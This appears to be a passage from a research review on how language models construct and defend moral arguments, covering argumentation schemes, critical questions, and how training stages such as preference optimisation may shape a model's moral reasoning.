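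The length of the trace doesn't seem to matter much. GLM had the longest traces relative to its justifications but the smallest advantage on the scores for the whole defence. Claude's reasoning summary was shorter than its justification but still easier to defend. However, Claude could see both texts when it defended the summary, which may explain why it did better. A fair test would give the model both texts in both conditions and change only which one it has to defend.

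### A narrow repertoire is not necessarily a weak one

Arguments from every scheme scored lowest on the grounds criterion, and average scores hardly differed between the common schemes. A model that mostly uses value-based practical reasoning may therefore defend its arguments as well as one that uses ten schemes equally often. A narrow range of schemes is worrying because users may miss other kinds of argument, such as comparisons with earlier cases, but it doesn't show that the model's arguments are bad.

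The comparison is weakened because each model chose its own argument for each dilemma. Models may use an argument from an established rule only where a clear rule exists, which would make the argument easy to defend. Researchers could test whether some schemes are harder for models in general by assigning different schemes for the same verdict on the same dilemma.

Questioning might also bring out considerations that a model's first answer omits. For instance, a model asked whether leniency works against another value would probably discuss fairness to other pupils. Researchers could label the replies to critical questions as well as the original arguments to see whether models use more schemes under questioning than in their initial advice.

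### Reasoning or imitation

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. A model that has learned to imitate moral reasoning might perform well without being competent. Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling the two apart the facsimile problem. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026) that he doesn't believe current AI systems are morally competent, though future ones might be.

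Haas and colleagues recommend testing models with adversarial questions they have not seen before. They also recommend varying each scenario, with some changes that matter morally and some that don't. In their example, lying to one's spouse is usually acceptable as part of a surprise party, but it is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. A competent model should take the party into account and ignore the day of the week.

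Henselmans and colleagues use critical questions to test whether a model only imitates the surface of moral reasoning. If it does, they argue, its defence should fail when someone challenges particular steps of its argument. The defences mostly held up, which they take as evidence against the strong version of the imitation view, at least for the dilemmas they used.

The result is evidence against a crude form of imitation, in which a model can write a persuasive paragraph but can't produce sensible replies to objections. It is weaker evidence against imitation by a model that has learned how people answer objections. Textbooks have listed Walton's critical questions for decades, and online debates are full of objections and replies. Adapting a question to a dilemma changes the names and the stakes, but a model could still match it to familiar requests to consider alternatives or side effects.

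*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that models learn standard moral arguments in training. The researchers gave models the premises of arguments from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* and asked for the conclusion. Removing the original passage from the prompt often raised the scores and otherwise barely lowered them. GPT-5.1's F1 score, for example, rose from 0.54 to 0.68 in one set-up. But the prompt still contained the premises, so the models could have inferred the conclusion instead of recalling it.

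The same study also gives reason to interpret poor scores cautiously, since Claude Opus 4.5's F1 score for recovering premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66 when the prompt stated how many premises to list. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a single test can't settle whether a model has a capacity, whether the model passes or fails. It also cautions against holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet. Henselmans and colleagues report no human scores, so we can't tell whether an average of 0.80 or a sufficiency score of 0.55 is better or worse than a thoughtful teacher would get.

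A model that has learned its answers may still be reasoning, just as a law student who has memorised the standard objections to a kind of contract can still apply them intelligently to a new one. The test is whether the answers change when the relevant facts do. A model that understands its own argument from consequences should withdraw the advice to keep quiet if silence would lead to the pupil's expulsion, but not if the essay was about history instead of geography.

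Kasat and colleagues use the term "moral ventriloquism" for the fluent moral language that models may have learned in training without the reasoning that normally goes with it. In some of the models they tested, the stated justification did not match the chosen action. They propose testing models with pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the action that logically follows.

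A model might also be able to defend any position equally well. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. Researchers could check how much this affects the scores by having each model defend both reporting and leniency under questioning. If both defences scored 0.80, the score would measure skill at argument and reveal little about why the model chose one verdict. Equal scores wouldn't prove that the model has no view of its own, because a good debater could also defend both sides equally well.

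Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that defending a verdict is different from holding to it. They report that the same models failed tests of whether their moral verdicts are coherent when the models act as agents. The companion paper, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), argues for testing structural conditions such as coherence before deciding which values a model should have.

### Justified concessions and evasion

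Suppose the teacher's model says this under questioning:

> If the school has a hardship fund that would cover the fees, a report would do much less harm, and I would recommend one.

This answer narrows the original advice for a specific reason, and the teacher can act on it by asking about the fund. The answer "A report might be better in some circumstances" also narrows the advice, but it doesn't specify the circumstances, so the teacher has nothing to check. A careful judge might give the first answer a better score for grounds. But the scoring has no separate criterion for whether a concession is justified, and both answers could lower the scores for commitment and sufficiency.

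Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge this. They searched the defences for phrases such as "you're right" or "on reflection" to separate honest concessions from evasion, but about 97% of defences contained none, so they could not tell the two apart this way. They interpret the models as mostly evading commitment, but some of Claude's failures could be reasonable qualifications, since the dilemmas are deliberately ambiguous.

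They recommend tests in which the model has a particular role and the people affected by its decision take part. The pupil, a classmate or the head teacher could then accept or reject a concession. This would show whether the concession answered someone's objection, but imperfectly, because the pupil has an obvious reason to accept any concession in her favour and a persuasive model might win agreement to a bad argument. The tests could also mix questions with known flaws and good ones. A model that concedes equally often to both is probably just giving way under pressure.

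### How well models write critical questions

The result of such a test depends on the questions as well as the answers. Henselmans and colleagues didn't report a separate check of whether the judge's questions were hard. If Claude tended to write easy ones, every model's score would be too high.

*Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) compared questions based on Walton's lists with questions that models wrote freely. The two kinds were complementary, because Walton's questions were mostly about the relations between premises, while the models' questions were more about evidence and the definitions of terms. For the advice to the teacher, a question from Walton's list would be "Does silence have bad consequences too?", and a freely written question might be "What makes a punishment 'too harsh'?"

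*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) describes a larger test, based on 220 short texts from debates and online discussions and about 5,000 questions about them. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled a question "useful" if its answer could challenge one of the arguments in the text. Each of eleven models then wrote three questions for each of 34 test texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with about 57% of its questions rated useful on average across three scoring methods. The true figure may be slightly higher, because the scoring matched new questions to ones people had already labelled and missed some useful questions that had no match.

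Many of the questions were formulaic. About half of those from two Qwen models asked either how the speaker dealt with some related matter or what evidence the speaker had for a claim. Claude also relied heavily on a question about evidence, but it was better at choosing which claim to challenge.

*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which thirteen teams built systems for the same task. The best system scored 67.6%, compared with 52.9% for the better of two simple baselines. Three of the four best teams used argumentation schemes, which tended to make the questions more useful but also more alike. Some systems misread the debate. When the moderator challenged Donald Trump, for instance, many of them wrote questions that supported the moderator's point instead of testing it.

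The winning team (Favero, Frases and colleagues, *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, 2025) had GPT-4o write four questions with schemes and four without, then select the best three. In the team's earlier experiments with small open models, 62.4% of the questions from the combined method were useful, compared with 57.7% without schemes and 56.5% with schemes alone.

Selecting useful questions was difficult. In another experiment, a small model chose useful questions 59.3% of the time, only slightly more often than random selection (55.9%). A perfect selector would have reached 93.5%, because a set of eight candidates nearly always contained three useful ones. Similarly, when models on the benchmark labelled questions as useful or not without human-labelled examples to match them against, their agreement with people was close to chance (a kappa of at most 0.1).

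All these models date from April 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable, so the percentages are probably out of date. The difference between writing a question and recognising a good one is still worth testing in current models. Researchers who use a model to question other models should have people rate a sample of its questions before interpreting the scores.

### Whether questions improve the reasoning

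If critical questions expose weak arguments, a model might reason better by asking them about its own arguments. *Critical-Questions-of-Thought* (Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons, 2024) tested this on 40 mathematics and reasoning problems. Its eight questions come from Stephen Toulmin's general model of argument, so they apply to any argumentation scheme. They include whether the premises have support and whether the conclusion follows from them.

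The model first writes a plan with premises and conclusions but no final answer. It then checks the plan against the eight questions. If at least seven answers are positive, it follows the plan to write its reply. Otherwise it starts again with a new plan. After five attempts the requirement drops to five positive answers, and after ten the model uses its latest plan anyway.

Scores rose by about 5% on average compared with both ordinary answers and simple step-by-step prompting. The researchers also tested two models with the plan but without the questions. Across both models and both kinds of problem, ordinary answers averaged about 8.1 out of 10. Planning alone raised this by 0.23, and the questions added another 0.25, about half of the total gain. With 20 problems of each kind, a single answer that improved from 4 to 9 could account for an increase of 0.25. GPT-4o scored all the answers,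 including its own, and the researchers sometimes prompted it to reconsider a score.

The method also depends on the model detecting its own mistakes. Castagna and colleagues found that some faulty plans passed the check, and that the questions mainly helped when the model could already reach the right answer on some attempts. They saw no sign that the questions led to answers the model would never have given otherwise.

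Later work also uses the questions to audit a model's reasoning. Chang and Chang's TRACE system includes a coverage score, which is the share of applicable critical questions answered in the reasoning. Answering four of seven questions would give a coverage of 0.57. Coverage can show that nobody considered the side effects of a decision, but it is a poor measure of quality if any reply counts. The three weak answers about the scholarship pupil would then get full coverage.

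Mathematical problems have correct answers, so researchers can check whether questioning helps. For moral advice, they could have a model write its advice, answer the critical questions and then revise the advice. A second copy of the model would revise its advice without the questions, to separate the effect of the questions from the effect of a second attempt. Teachers who didn't know how each piece of advice was produced could then judge which one better addressed the facts of the case and the interests of the people in it.

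## Working out what training contributes

A model's habits of argument could come from any stage of its training, or from none. Henselmans and colleagues labelled about 70% of their texts as value-based practical reasoning, but we can't tell from that figure whether the models learned to argue this way from human writing, from people who rated their answers, or from a document setting out the developer's principles. To find the cause, researchers have to compare one model before and after a stage of training, or change one part of the training while keeping the rest the same. Three recent studies come close to doing this for moral arguments, though none counted argumentation schemes.

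### Six possible causes

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Human text | The model is already narrow after pretraining, and people who answer the same dilemmas are narrow too. |
| Preference ratings | The repertoire narrows during preference optimisation, and raters score the favoured scheme above others that support the same verdict. |
| Developers' written principles | Models trained on different principles argue differently. |
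| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | The repertoire narrows at this stage, probably most of all in the reasoning traces. |
| The dilemmas | The same model uses more schemes when the questions are of a different kind. |
| The labelling | Trained people find more schemes in the same texts than the model judge did. |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Human text almost certainly contributes to the narrow range of schemes, since a few schemes also dominate collections of human arguments. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would use a fairly narrow range even before it was trained on ratings of its answers.

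Preference ratings could then turn a mild habit into a strong one. This kind of training rewards highly rated answers and usually penalises the model for moving far from where it started. If all answers with the same scheme earn the same reward, the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives each scheme a share in proportion to this product:

old share × e^(reward / penalty strength)

Suppose a model starts with 40% value-based practical reasoning, 30% consequences, 20% established rule and 10% analogy. Raters like the last three equally but reward value-based answers slightly more, by an amount equal to the penalty strength. The product for value-based practical reasoning is 0.4 × 2.72, or 1.09, while the others still add up to 0.6. Its new share is 1.09 / 1.69, or 64%. If the extra reward were twice as large, the share would be 83%. The effective number of schemes would fall from 3.3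 to 2.2 in the first case and 1.4 in the second.

If raters liked all four schemes equally, the shares would stay the same under the formula. Real training can deviate from the formula, for example when a rare scheme never appears in the answers raters see. But anyone who blames the ratings for a model's narrow range of schemes still needs evidence that raters prefer some schemes to others.

### Before and after preference optimisation

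Samway and colleagues measured the consequence-duty gap on their trolley problems for four open models, first after supervised fine-tuning and again after direct preference optimisation. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, without a separate model to predict the ratings. The last column converts the gap into the share of rationales that were consequentialist.

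| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Consequentialist share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.26 | 0.15 | 63% to 58% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.04 | -0.10 | 52% to 45% |
| Tülu 3 70B | -0.07 | -0.12 | 47% to 44% |
| Instella 3B | 0.26 | 0.33 | 63% to 67% |

The rationales shifted towards duty in the three larger models and away from it in the smallest. Samway and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may reinforce rule-based ethics in larger models.

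Four comparisons are too few to support this. If preference optimisation had no consistent effect and each change was as likely to be a rise as a fall, at least three of the four would still go in the same direction 62.5% of the time. Even agreement among all four would occur by chance one time in eight. The average change is about -0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly -0.22 to +0.09.

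The comparisons also aren't independent. The three models whose gap fell all come from the Allen Institute for AI, which may have used similar preference data for them. Instella, from AMD, is the smallest model and the only one from another developer, so its different result could reflect its size or its data.

The models' decisions changed more consistently than their reasons. After preference optimisation, the models saved the larger group more often, with Tülu's score rising from 0.80 to 0.88 (1 means always). Three models therefore made more consequentialist choices while giving fewer consequentialist reasons. Egalitarianism could explain both changes, since egalitarian reasons count as deontological but tend to accompany decisions to save the larger group. If preference optimisation mainly taught the models to write that every life has equal value, the gap between consequentialist and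 deontological reasons would fall, and the models could save more lives. A breakdown by rationale at each checkpoint would test this.

None of these results shows a repertoire narrowing. In OLMo 2 32B, the two kinds of rationale became more evenly balanced. Supervised fine-tuning came before the first checkpoint, so any narrowing it caused would not appear in the comparison.

### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

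Samway and colleagues also paired six reasoning models with similar models that don't write a separate trace. The gap averaged 0.16 higher for the reasoning models, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041), but the models in each pair differ in more than one way.

| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Gap | Main difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | QwQ 32B | -0.09 to 0.18 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning |
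| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 to 0.05 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1 Distill Llama 8B | -0.08 to 0.26 | Training on text from DeepSeek R1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | R1 Distill Llama 70B | -0.12 to -0.09 | Training on text from DeepSeek R1 |
| Qwen 3 30B | Qwen 3 30B, reasoning on | -0.04 to 0.13 | A setting in the prompt |
| Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 32B, reasoning on | -0.23 to -0.01 | A setting in the prompt |

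The last two pairs each compare a single model with its reasoning mode off and on. The training is the same in both modes, so it can't explain the difference. Without these two pairs, the average increase is still 0.15 but no longer statistically significant (p ≈ 0.2). The two distilled Llama models were trained on R1's writing, which is a form of supervised fine-tuning. That leaves only QwQ and R1 as evidence of what reinforcement learning on reasoning does, and their gaps moved in opposite directions.

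The instructions also differed, since only the ordinary models were told to reason in a scratchpad. A model might well argue differently in a private reasoning trace than in a scratchpad it was told to use.

Switching the reasoning mode on raised the gap by 0.17 in one Qwen 3 model and 0.22 in the other, more than preference optimisation changed it in any of the four models above. Researchers who compare an early checkpoint in one mode with a later checkpoint in the other could easily mistake the effect of the mode for an effect of training.

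Samway and colleagues found that small models such as GPT-4.1 nano and Gemma 3 4B tended to give more consequentialist rationales than larger models from the same families. They suggest that this is because developers put less safety training into small models. They may be right, but small models are also less capable, and the researchers did not measure how much safety training each model received.

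### Kohlberg's stages and alignment training

Kasat and colleagues attribute the large share of model answers at Kohlberg's top two stages (86%) to alignment training, which is meant to make a model helpful and harmless. They argue that raters reward answers that mention human rights, universal principles and the reduction of harm, so models learn to write this way about any moral dilemma.

This is a plausible account of the ratings, but the study didn't measure them. It compared three groups of models, labelled "Base-RLHF", "coding-tuned" and "reasoning-tuned". RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference optimisation. Despite the first label, none of the 13 models is a base model, meaning one that has had only pretraining. The comparison can therefore show at most whether extra training in coding or reasoning makes a difference, not what the training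 shared by all three groups contributes.

The groups did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.065), though among the largest models, those trained for reasoning scored somewhat higher than the others. This result is no evidence against the explanation, for the same reason that a significant result would have been poor evidence for it. The test also treats 234 observations as independent although they come from only 13 models, so its p-values look more precise than they are.

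Kasat and colleagues partly rely on a coding model, Qwen3-30B Coder, as a substitute for a model without alignment training. They reason that it had less training on moral answers, and report that it used a sparser moral vocabulary and scored lower than comparable general models. The figures for individual models don't support the claim about lower scores. The coding model's average stage was 5.33, the same as DeepSeek R1's and higher than those of six other models, including GPT-4o (5.22) and the similarly sized Qwen3-32B (5.00). The sparser vocabulary could be an effect of training, but a single model is weak evidence for that.

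The human baseline has a similar problem. The study cites the Moral Machine experiment as one source of its human figures, but that experiment recorded people's choices and did not sort their reasons into Kohlberg's stages, so it can't have supplied the figures. Models may still use the language of universal principles more than people do, but the size of the difference is unknown.

Another difficulty, which Kasat and colleagues acknowledge, is that Kohlberg's top stages closely resemble what alignment training aims for. A judge that looks for talk of rights and principles will find it in models trained to talk that way, but this doesn't show whether the talk is empty. The three judges they tested were also models with alignment training, and the study didn't check their labels against people's. Running the same six dilemmas on a base model and its later checkpoints, with human coders for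 a sample, would test the explanation much better.

### Training a model on its own judgments

The clearest evidence that training can change moral arguments comes from researchers who trained a model themselves. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) rewarded a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, for writing moral arguments that the model itself judged to be better.

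The study used 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, among them *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program checked that the two duties in each dilemma could not both be fulfilled, so that the model could not resolve the dilemma with a compromise. For every dilemma, the model argued from each of five ethical frameworks in turn: Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory.

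The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and compared all 28 possible pairs of answers in both orders. If it preferred a different answer when the order changed, the pair counted as a tie. Training strengthened whatever led to the answers that won most often. The judging instructions covered 15 aspects of argument quality, including whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. These are close to the criteria Henselmans and colleagues used to score answers to critical questions.

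The self-judged reward had some connection to what people consider a good argument. When the untrained model compared pairs of human-written arguments, it left about a third of the pairs undecided but agreed with human raters on 78.5% of the rest.

The researchers then compared the answers from the second round of training with those from the first. "Must" and "should" became more frequent under every framework, with increases ranging from 24% under Kantian deontology to 49% under care ethics. "Because" became 22–29% less frequent under four frameworks, but only 2% less frequent under social contract theory. Concessions such as "although" and "even if" also became rarer. Within each group of eight answers, those with more "must" and "should" tended to earn a higher reward, and no other feature was more strongly linked to the reward.

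The trained model became more insistent, but part of the rise in "must" came from its answers getting longer, from 780 to 1,078 words over the whole of training. The rise between the two rounds was 1.01 standard deviations, but only 0.26 after adjusting for length.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the starting model and the trained model on three sets of questions that this training did not include. The first row of the table covers the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, the next three cover posts from people seeking advice, and the last covers fables.

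| Measure | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model gave firmer and more stable verdicts, but it was no less sycophantic and slightly worse at interpreting fables. Researchers who measured moral judgment only by stability under reordering would have concluded that the training worked.

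In the scholarship case, an answer from early in such training might read like this:

> I wouldn't report her, because she would probably have to leave the school, even if a report might deter other pupils.

A later answer might be:

> You must not report her. She would lose her place at the school, and you must protect it.

Both are arguments from consequences, although the second sounds much more like an appeal to duty. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues counted words and grammatical features and assigned the model its ethical frameworks, so we can't tell from their results whether its repertoire became narrower. The wording changed in similar ways under all five frameworks, which suggests that the model learned a tone more than a moral theory. It even used less Kantian vocabulary in its Kantian answers after training.

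A change of tone can still affect a count of schemes. A judge might label the second answer "established rule" because it repeats "must", and researchers comparing several checkpoints would then report a shift towards rules when only the wording had changed. The second answer also leaves out the point about deterrence, along with "even if". If training discourages concessions in general, answers may contain fewer considerations, and a researcher who labels every argument would find fewer schemes.

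The novels probably aren't the cause of the new tone. Repeating the training with dilemmas generated by a model reproduced about 69% of the significant changes in language, at nearly full strength. But the experiment trained only one small model and ran each version once. It also had no separate, fixed judge, so the tone could come from the model judging its own work or from any reward for argument quality.

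In the main version, the training did not directly adjust the model's private reasoning, but the reasoning still shrank from 392 to 265 words and shared fewer words with the answer. Ratings of visible answers can therefore affect reasoning traces too. In the study by Henselmans and colleagues, value-based practical reasoning was slightly more common in the traces than in the justifications, but preference ratings may still be the source of this scheme.

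### What developers ask for

Developers also publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

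In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules and decision procedures. Most of the document describes considerations for Claude to weigh. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it is less interested in Claude's ethical theorising than in whether Claude knows how to be ethical in a specific situation.

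Neither company tells its models which schemes to use, but some of the guidance could favour particular ones.

| Guidance | Scheme it might favour | In the scholarship case |
|---|---|---|
| Account for foreseeable consequences (OpenAI) | Consequences | A report would end the scholarship. |
| Follow social and professional norms (OpenAI) | Established rule | Teachers at this school report copying. |
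| Attend to the circumstances of those affected (OpenAI) | Need for help | The pupil is struggling and needs support. |
| Help people pursue what matters to them (OpenAI) | Value-based practical reasoning | You want her to learn honest work, and a private talk would achieve that. |
| Weigh values instead of applying strict rules (Anthropic) | Value-based practical reasoning | Her education matters more here than a uniform penalty. |

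OpenAI's guidance could encourage at least four schemes, so it probably doesn't explain why one scheme dominates a model's arguments. Anthropic's constitution is a more likely explanation, since a model that learned to follow it would often argue from what is valuable in a situation to what someone should do.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's values as deontological principles and rules of action, and contrasts them with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. He is describing the documents, and the models' arguments could easily have a different character, because a rule to minimise harm will often lead a model to argue from consequences. Mowshowitz also quotes a passage in which the model may help a user reflect before sending an angry email, for instance by pointing out consequences the user has overlooked.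 A model that did this would be following OpenAI's rule by arguing from consequences.

Claude's constitution can't have directly caused most of the value-based practical reasoning that Henselmans and colleagues found. About 72% of the reasoning texts had that label, and even if all of Claude's did, the other seven models would still average 68%. The constitution could have influenced the results indirectly, because Claude was also the judge, and its training might have led it to look for values in every model's texts.

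It would be hard to learn much by comparing OpenAI's models from before and after its update to the Model Spec. Mowshowitz considers the new version philosophically similar to the old one, so the principles may have changed much less than the models did. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Such a document is evidence of what a developer wants, but only training experiments can show how much of it ends up in the models' arguments.

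### Following one model through its training

The most direct experiment would put the same dilemmas to one open model after each stage of training (pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning) and label all the answers the same way. With five answers to each of 200 dilemmas, a share of 70% would have a margin of error between three and six percentage points, depending on how similar the five answers are. The table shows invented results for the share of value-based practical reasoning.

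| Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 68% | 70% | 70% | Human text, the dilemmas or the labelling |
| 35% | 66% | 68% | 70% | Example answers |
| 35% | 40% | 68% | 70% | Preference ratings |
| 35% | 38% | 42% | 70% | Training on reasoning |

If the result looked like the first row, researchers would need further comparisons. They could put the dilemmas to people, ask the model other kinds of questions, and have trained coders label a sample.

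Base models are awkward to question because they continue a text instead of answering it. Given the teacher's question, a base model might write three more questions. Researchers can present the case as a letter to an advice column and let the model continue from "My advice is". They can also show it a few questions with answers, but these examples influence its own answers in ways that are easy to underestimate. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave their untrained model four selected examples, it changed its verdict after reordering in 2.1% of cases, fewer than after training. It also accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, compared with 5.2% without examples. Researchers should therefore give every checkpoint the same prompt, and any examples should use different schemes in equal numbers.

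The labels need checking at each stage too, because the judge's errors may change if answers become more insistent during training.

### Scoring one verdict under different schemes

A second experiment would test directly whether raters prefer certain schemes. Researchers would write several arguments for the same verdict, each using a different scheme, and compare the scores that raters give them. The dilemma has to contain enough facts for every scheme. For the scholarship case, they could add that the school handbook allows a private warning for a first offence, that the school let another pupil rewrite a copied essay last year, and that a specialist on academic misconduct recommends second attempts.

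| Scheme | Argument for leniency |
|---|---|
| Consequences | Don't report her. A report would cost her the scholarship and probably her place at the school. |
| Value-based practical reasoning | Don't report her. You value education and want her to write honestly, and a second essay will teach her that. |
| Established rule | Don't report her. The handbook allows a private warning for a first offence, and this is her first. |
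| Analogy | Don't report her. The school let a pupil rewrite a copied essay last year, and the two cases are alike. |
| Expert opinion | Don't report her. A specialist on academic misconduct recommends a second attempt in cases like this. |

People could rate these texts, and so could the reward models that developers train to predict human ratings. Each text needs a counterpart that uses the same scheme to argue for reporting the pupil, because a high rating might reflect a preference for leniency rather than for the scheme. Writing each argument once with "must" and once with milder wording would show how much the ratings depend on tone. All the texts should be the same length, and those in the same tone should be equally confident. With 100 dilemmas, five schemes, two verdicts and two tones, the experiment would need 2,000 texts.

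For models trained by direct preference optimisation, researchers can get similar information without a reward model. They calculate how probable each text is according to the model before and after this stage, and use the ratio:

implied reward = penalty strength × log(probability after / probability before)

Suppose training triples the probability of the value-based argument and raises the probability of each alternative by half. The value-based argument has become twice as likely relative to the alternatives. If the same result held across many paraphrases and dilemmas, a scheme that started with 40% of the model's arguments should rise to about 57%. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 would be suitable because their checkpoints from before and after training are public. The calculation depends on exact wording, so one text per scheme would be very weak evidence.

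### Changing the training itself

Comparing checkpoints can show when a model's repertoire narrows, but each stage of training changes many things at once. To test the effect of the ratings alone, researchers could train three copies of the same supervised fine-tuned model. The first copy would learn from the original preference data. The second would learn from data balanced so that value-based practical reasoning wins exactly half of its comparisons with other schemes. The third would learn from data in which a coin toss decides which answer in each pair counts as better.

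If the range of schemes narrows only with the original data, the raters' preference for certain schemes is probably responsible. If it narrows just as much in the copy trained on coin tosses, optimisation itself is a more likely cause than the raters' preferences. Each version would need several training runs, because a single run can drift in one direction by chance.

Researchers could test written principles in the same way. They could train one copy of a model on documents that give rules and another on documents that give values to weigh, with both sets agreeing about which acts are acceptable. If both copies then recommended that the teacher spare the pupil, one because the handbook allows a warning and the other because the pupil's education matters, the documents would have changed the arguments but not the verdict.
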